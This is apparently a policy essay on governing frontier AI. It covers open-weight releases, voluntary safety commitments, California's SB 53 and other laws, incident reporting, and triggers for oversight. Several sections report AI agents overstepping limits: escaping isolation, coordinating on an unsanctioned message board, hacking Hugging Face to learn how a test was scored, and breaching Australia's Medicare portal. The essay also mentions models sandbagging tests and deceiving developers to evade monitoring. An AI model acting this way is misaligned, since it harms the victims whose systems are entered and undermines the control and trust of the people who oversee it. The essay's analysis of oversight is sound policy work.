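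Informed people disagree about how close that point is. Lambert wrote in July that releasing Mythos's weights would have done relatively minor harm, but expected later models to be more dangerous. Mowshowitz thought Mythos was in a different category because it could carry out attacks on its own and at scale. He gave a 10% chance that people would regret K3's release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. He expected an open model to match Mythos by the end of the year. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expected releases like K3 to bring both a boom in entrepreneurship and "various unknown unknowns."

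### Ball, Sacks and official warnings

K3 also started a public argument about whether the US government should discourage companies from using Chinese open models. On 17 July, the day after K3 came out, David Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with data centre bans and proposals for officials to approve models before release. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules," he warned. In a statement to Axios, he blamed "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

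In a later thread, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually realise that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. The administration would not need to ban them. Agencies could warn, for instance, that a model might contain a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker), and the warning "needn't be that well justified". Banks and other regulated businesses would then avoid the models. Ball advised against frightening the big cloud companies into dropping them, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

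Sacks attacked the thread and, according to Mowshowitz, thought it would lock in a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ball replied that several federal departments, NASA and Congress had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, "citing ill-justified claims of danger", and that this had all happened under Trump. Emil Michael, an Under Secretary of War, said that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek's models and allowed waivers. Ball's and Michael's accounts could both be true, because an agency can block software on its own computers without a statute.

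Mowshowitz insists that Ball was predicting a policy, not recommending one. The thread is more ambiguous, since Ball discusses how much regulatory risk would be too much and calls the result "a happy middle ground". But Ball also wrote that models like K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous, and afterwards repeated his long-standing support for openness. He thinks the most capable models are not yet too dangerous to publish, but are getting close.

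Poorly justified warnings would certainly help OpenAI by keeping its richest customers away from a cheaper product. They would also move policy away from any reasonable account of the public interest, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture. But there is no evidence that OpenAI caused such a policy. In 2025, a year before the thread, officials had considered an advisory against Chinese AI companies, trade restrictions, and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Sacks has his own interests as an AI investor. Ball says that while he was in government, self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models and give them away.

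The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025. But Zhou reports that by October 2026 it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over recent accusations of large-scale copying from American models. A warning about Chinese models would at least need to identify the danger. The China specialist Samm Sacks, quoted by Semafor, argues that data security depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. An American bank that runs K3 on its own computers does not have to send its customers' data to China, though the model could still have hidden faults.

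### Rules for open-weight releases

Lawmakers could exempt open models from safety rules, as OpenAI has proposed for federal law. This would protect researchers and startups, but it would make little sense for the most capable models. A developer would face audits if it sold access to a dangerous model but none if it gave the model away, even though it could later stop selling access but could not recall a released model. An exemption based on capability would still cover most open models and would avoid this problem. Anthropic supports a version of this, with compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and none for weaker models from startups and universities.

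Testing before release is more important for open models because developers can't recall the weights afterward. It also has to be harsher, since testers should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. OpenAI ran this kind of test in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It remained weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 and added little to what existing open models could do. OpenAI was judging its own product, but an independent evaluator could repeat the experiment.

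Developers can also make safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data, so it never learned the material. The model withstood further training on 300 million tokens of such text much better than models with ordinary safeguards did. However, it could still use dangerous information included in its input. The largest models in the study also had only 6.9 billion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

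American testing rules have a gap, because Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary review and Congress cannot make it do so. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. Without such cooperation, Washington can only restrict what Chinese developers need from abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Restricting chips might delay the next model, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

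Placing legal duties on hosts, the cloud companies that run open models for customers, would recover some of the lost visibility, because few people can run the largest models themselves. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes and need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A law could require hosts to identify their heaviest customers, keep records and cut off those who launch attacks. The White House considered a much harsher liability proposal, which would have required hosts to guarantee the models' security. Mowshowitz calls that proposal a de facto ban that would only send business elsewhere.

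Duties on hosts would also become less effective as models shrink. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. If large open models trail the frontier by at least four months, host duties would help control access to a given ability for at most eight months before home computers could run a model that has it. During that time, attackers could still use a foreign host or rent chips and run the model themselves.

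Society-wide defences do not depend on anyone's cooperation. Lambert sees the lag between closed and open models as a natural buffer that gives defenders time to prepare for abilities that will soon be public. He wants a crash programme to build government capacity to evaluate models, and fears that heavy restrictions on open weights would persuade people that they no longer needed to prepare. Defenders mostly know how to prepare for hacking. They need to install updates quickly, remove forgotten passwords and keys, and shorten the delay that Epoch AI exploited in Firefox. Six months is enough for much of that work but far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the case for testing before release is strongest for models that could help make a biological weapon.

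## How self-regulation compares with law

In the United States, most testing of frontier models before release still depends on companies' voluntary commitments. Developers have made three main rounds of commitments to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked whether companies kept the first two. Statutes have a shorter record because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Chemical companies and nuclear operators tried to regulate themselves decades earlier, and their results provide some longer-term evidence.

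### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of faults, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, reward people who report weaknesses, and help users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they kept these promises.

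In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

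The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst at showing that they protected model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information about their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models.

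These scores measure only what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, even though it might have a good reason for keeping quiet. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either and earned the points automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

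The study also cannot show that the commitments changed how companies behaved. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the kind of company making them, and require companies to publish what they did to meet them.

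### The Seoul commitments and the ratings of frameworks

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more precise. Signatories, eventually 20 of them, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

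By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in older dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. It calculated that a company copying the best parts of every framework would score 52%. SaferAI campaigns for stricter standards and its criteria are demanding, but the 52% figure is hard to dismiss because it compares companies only with what their competitors already do.

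The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published a broader rating the same month. Its expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or lower.

OpenAI scored 83% in the study of the White House commitments but only 33% when SaferAI rated its framework in 2025. The first score measures whether OpenAI did what it had promised and the second whether its plans were good enough, so a company can score well on the first even if its promises are weak.

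Even when the facts are clear, the wording of a voluntary commitment can leave room to dispute whether a company kept it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took about three weeks to publish its first safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for such reports, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model.

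### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the third set of promises, the White House Accord, on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

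The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them for all six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
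| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The dates are an improvement on 2023, and anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline without completing an audit, and the standards it adopts in January would be its own. The promise to hire an auditor also requires the least change from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already let outside evaluators in. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

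The accord has no penalties, but a government can still act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices. The Federal Trade Commission has that power, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the White House task force. A company that worries about such cases may promise less.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Later that decade the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. In its first decade the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association expelled no members for ignoring the codes.

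Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases to compare thousands of plants, adjusting for each plant's size and the toxicity of its chemicals. Members did no better than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to other members.

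Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members polluted more than comparable plants, by about 16%, but that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. Who bears the harm may explain the difference, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and endangers its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, self-regulation, like competition, works best on dangers that already cost the company money.

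Self-regulation worked better among American nuclear operators. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant and reports the results to the other operators' chief executives. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990, but the government was also tightening its own rules in that period, so the fall cannot all be attributed to the institute.

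*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania largely ignored years of warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing account of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The industry's inspectors had found the problem first, but the owner took them seriously only after a public regulator used its power.

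Early Responsible Care had no inspections, no consequences for failure and no regulator with the power to close a plant. A 2010 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel supports the importance of the regulator. It found that American factories that had promised to audit themselves for environmental violations were more likely to do so if government inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. But factories that had promised under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to follow through, so pressure to sign is a poor substitute for later inspections.

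Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and an accident at one hurts the reputation of all. However, the electricity companies of the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes and spend money on safety without losing customers to each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers. These three companies have discussed a joint body modeled on the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public must generally join that body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. The AI companies' body would have no federal AI regulator behind it.

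### What the laws add

The laws require much the same things as companies' voluntary commitments. CSIS found four duties in every text it compared, including the Seoul commitments: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks, and reducing them. The main difference is that companies cannot opt out of a law and can be punished for breaking it.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start |
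|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report risks from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish and follow a framework; register with the state | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General | January 2027 |
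| Illinois law | Publish and follow a framework; yearly outside audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million for later violations | Attorney General | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, keep models secure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

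For a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.02% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $150 million. The Californian fine could hurt if a company broke the law many times or if a public finding drove customers away, but the amount alone would not make a developer delay a valuable model.

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, which most earlier promises left vague. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. The state can therefore learn about models before the public has access to them. But California exempts these assessments and all incident reports from its public records law, according to the text published by Sidley, so the public cannot easily learn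 what they contain.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, defends this light approach. Officials may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The report therefore proposes letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose their evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. On this view, SB 53 serves to gather facts for a later law, so its success depends on whether the state learns about the events that matter.

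### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had announced that this was its first release to be treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a precaution it took without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

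OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign of them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this one lacked. In the same safety report, OpenAI promoted the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". The two abilities are not necessarily the same, so much of the case depends on what OpenAI's own wording means.

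The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune reported that experts questioned whether the company had put in place the safeguards its framework requires for widespread internal use of a powerful model. Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers only in August, so none of the laws has much of an enforcement record yet.

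Ambiguity is a predictable result of a law that binds companies to their own documents. A developer that promises an outside test before every release and skips one has broken SB 53, but a developer that promises outside tests "where appropriate" and never runs any probably has not. The law specifies the subjects that a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and the security of weights, but not how strict the framework must be. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project objects that companies write the standards others use to grade them, and finds that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model.

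A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training would therefore probably have been lawful under SB 53 even if the promise had been part of its legal framework. The law's contribution is limited to requiring developers to follow their current frameworks, not mislead the public about doing so, and disclose any changes that weaken them.

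The EU's law goes further because the statute itself requires developers to reduce serious risks. The Commission can find that a developer followed its own framework faithfully and still did too little. California may move in the same direction. In September Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His office announced the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to the companies. Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise regulatory markets, was one of the advisers.

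### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

California's strongest response to the attack on Hugging Face has relied on much older laws. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta uses OpenAI's voluntary assurances as evidence of deception, arguing that the company misled the public by saying it tested dangerous models in secure conditions under constant oversight.

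Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Other states were also relying on general law. In August, several wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law.

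This gives some support to Perault's view that existing law can deal with AI. But the suit came four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide it. Under general law, officials also had to rely on what others had already found out. The states based their letter on facts "already in the public record", including press reports of earlier warning signs.

California Attorney General Bonta's investigation shows that an investigator with legal powers can get a company to disclose more than it has published. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. According to the complaint, it has since admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, and Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

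### The Medicare breach and the legal deadlines

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI took at least 63 days to tell the government, counting from 30 June to 1 September.

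The incident-reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days in American state law do not make legislation clearly better than self-regulation, because of what the laws count as an incident.

| Rule | Deadline after discovery | In force in June 2026? | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Yes | Probably not |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
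| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, for companies that signed | Possibly |

As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the state laws generally require an event to cause actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, to be reportable. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, though in California the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that looks at health records without injuring anybody would therefore not be reportable unless it also deceived OpenAI in this way. The European code is broader because it names cyberattacks, but it applies to models that a company sells in the EU, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an experimental model that attacked a computer in Australia.

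The Hugging Face attack, which was far larger, confirms this reading. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Scott Wiener, the law's author, says Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. He has a good argument, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is awkward for the Carnegie report's defence of SB 53 that a law meant to gather evidence about dangerous models did not require a report on the best-known case so far.

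OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack anyway, on 21 July. In August it said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier, as Fortune reported. One expert told the magazine that a stricter law might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The public learned more from the voluntary disclosure of the attack than through the statute, although OpenAI chose when to speak and Hugging Face already knew. Medicare's managers apparently did not know about the attack on Medicare, and the company stayed silent about it for much longer.

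Even under a broader definition, the victim might not be warned. Developers send their reports to California's emergency office, which has no general duty to tell the victim. Ordinary data breach laws do not help much, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and Medicare could not report an intrusion it had not noticed. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to notify the owner of any outside system that their models enter without permission.

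The other gap is that every deadline in the table starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack began. California's new recommendations would widen incident reporting, but a shorter deadline would achieve little unless developers also had to keep records of what their agents do and check them promptly.

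## When a frontier system needs government oversight

An incident report reaches officials after something has gone wrong. To involve them earlier, a law needs a trigger, a fact that brings a model or its developer under the rules. As triggers, lawmakers have mostly considered the computing power used in training, a model's abilities in tests, the developer's size or spending, and the developer's own use of a model before release. A serious incident can also trigger stronger measures than a report.

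### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts. The usual estimate for a large language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Officials can estimate the computation needed to train a model from its planned size and amount of training data, so they can learn which models to watch months before they exist. For example, a model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would take about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. California's SB 53 makes use of such early estimates by covering developers as soon as they start training a frontier model, according to the National Law Review.

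But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. The disclosed figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, according to a clarification reported by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

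This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough to cover its developer. As someone noted in a reply in the same thread, Kaplan's wording leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. But several of the law's duties apply to individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and must report a loss of control as an incident only if it involves a frontier model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore seem to fall outside both duties, though some were among the best in the world.

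The problem will probably grow, since Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability, a model that needs 10^26 operations in 2026 would need only 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10^25, the EU's level, but that would cover more small developers.

In California, only the legislature can make that change because an amendment removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure.

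Developers can also stay below a threshold by leaving some computation out of the total. If the developer in the example above uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, its total is 9.2 × 10^25. Using 10^25 more to generate artificial text for the model to learn from would take it past 10^26, but only if the law counts those operations. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but does not mention artificial text. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a definition must settle, such as whether to count failed training runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release.

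They also point out that training is no longer the only stage at which more computing can improve a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, did better on many tasks when it had longer to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and was almost certainly below the threshold.

### Tested capability

A capability trigger is closer to what lawmakers care about. Someone decides in advance which ability would be intolerable without safeguards, and a model that has it triggers stricter duties. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and use weapons of mass destruction. Testers can check for this ability by giving novices a simulated task, letting only some use the model, and comparing how many succeed with and without it.

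Such trials can easily be too small. If 10 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 20 succeed without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could run this trial and truthfully report that it found no significant effect. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about 9 points and the effect would be clear.

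Test scores are also hard to turn into thresholds. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark could be a small gain in ability or a large one. This matters less if the trigger is a specific task, such as completing a simulated attack without human help, because a model either completes it or doesn't. But a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers did too little to elicit it, or if the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

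### The developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment proposes regulating the company instead of the model. A law would cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount per year on AI research or computing, and it would apply to everything risky the company does. American law regulates banks and insurers in a similar way, partly because their products change quickly. One advantage is that the law could address risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee.

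Kaplan's figures strengthen the case for this proposal. Anthropic would easily exceed a spending threshold of $1 billion a year, so the law would cover all its models, however little computing power each one took.

A spending test would miss a team of 30 people who retrain a published model for $2 million and make it dangerous. The revenue exemptions in American state laws leave a similar gap. A large developer could also try to get below the spending threshold by moving researchers to an affiliate or having a partner pay for its computing. Lawmakers can reduce this avoidance by counting affiliates' spending together. Spending is also easier to audit than a training run because investors and tax authorities already check company accounts.

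A law that covers the right companies achieves little if the duties it imposes are weak. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. Bullock thinks that California has no realistic way to demand more, but that a federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could fix this.

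### Use inside the company

Models can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to them. SB 53 requires developers to report on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A model that staff start using the day after one report could run for almost three months before the next report is due.

A law could trigger oversight based on the work that models do rather than on the calendar. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A regulator could inspect a developer once AI performs more than an agreed share of its research. But the share depends on how the developer counts. If a model writes all the code for an experiment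 that a person designed, the company could call the work almost entirely automated or mostly human.

The recommendations the Governor of California released in November would go further. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement.

Outsiders cannot see internal use, which makes this trigger easy to evade. A company might call a model a prototype or say that its staff are only testing it. Employees are the most likely to notice this kind of evasion. Bullock wants the law to protect those who report a substantial and specific danger, even if their employer has broken no law. The June draft of the federal bill protected only those who reported a violation.

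### A serious incident

An incident trigger starts oversight after a harm or near miss has happened, so it requires no forecasting. It works well if small failures come before large ones, as they often do in aviation, but badly if the first failure is a catastrophe.

California's incident reports can be short. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) says they must include the incident's nature and date, and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. A stronger rule could require a developer that reports an incident to stop similar tests until an independent evaluator has checked its containment.

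Developers hold most of the evidence, so they can avoid triggering oversight by classifying an escape as an expected test result or by deleting records early. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting members of the public report incidents too. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reports that a US House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to preserve forensic records.

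### The attack on Hugging Face under each trigger

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyber operations. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined in breaking into Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the test. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

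| Trigger | Would it have applied before the attack? | What it could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes for OpenAI, by outside estimates; unclear for the model in the test | A safety framework |
| Tested capability | Probably, if results from earlier models counted | Stricter containment |
| Size or spending | Yes | Any duty that lawmakers place on large developers |
| Internal use | Yes, if testing counts as use | A check on isolation and monitoring before the test |
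| Serious incident | Only because of an earlier incident | An inspection before the next test |

OpenAI met SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, so the law already applied to it when its agents attacked. The law required the company to follow its own safety framework, but it did not require an outsider to check whether the test was isolated. Changing the thresholds would not have added that requirement.

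The capability trigger is circular here, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how capable its agents were. A regulator could avoid this by presuming that each new model is at least as capable as the one before. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February, so the presumption would have required strict containment in July.

An incident trigger might also have helped. Another OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal in June, and a quick report of that breach could have warned officials before the larger attack, but only if OpenAI had noticed the breach and the law had covered it.

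Basing oversight on both a developer's size and its internal use of models fits the case best. OpenAI's size was known without measuring any model, and the danger came from its internal testing. A law could have required large developers to get independent confirmation that a test was isolated before running agents with dangerous abilities. The law would have to define testing as a form of use, or the company's lawyers could argue that it isn't.

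### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the marginal-risk test for open models, give reasons to be wary of early intervention. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

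If banks and hospitals take time to adopt a new model, officials can use that time to see which harms occur and help people prepare for them, so a high test score is a poor reason to stop the model. Acting too early can delay useful products and occupy a regulator's few engineers with dangers that never appear. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones, and for producing information that lawmakers can use later.

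The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument. It did little lasting damage, and governments learned more about containment from it than from most forecasts. But slow adoption offered no protection, because the agents did harm before any customer had adopted them.

The main reply is that some harms cannot be undone. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a serious failure, and three months of extra tests would catch half of all such failures but cost the public $200 million in delayed benefits. If officials could stop the failure within days, it might cost $2 billion, so the tests would save an expected $10 million and would not be worthwhile. If nobody could stop it and it cost $100 billion, the same tests would save an expected $500 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

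The chance of failure is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how much damage would occur before anyone could stop it. Early intervention is therefore easiest to justify for models that could help spread a disease, dangerous models whose weights a company plans to publish, and models that might escape human control. It is much harder to justify for harms that a court can compensate later. The weakness of this reply is that nobody knows the real probabilities, and an advocate can justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster.

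Early regulation also doesn't have to stop models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its main value, at least for now, is gathering evidence before dangerous properties become obvious. Bullock adds that a government cannot build expertise in days or even months, so it has to start before an emergency. Someone who accepts Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view could support both gathering evidence and building expertise early. It is harder to decide when officials may block a model based on a prediction.

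### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two Claude models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Bullock describes the result as a programme led by the National Security Agency to evaluate what frontier models can do in cyberattacks.

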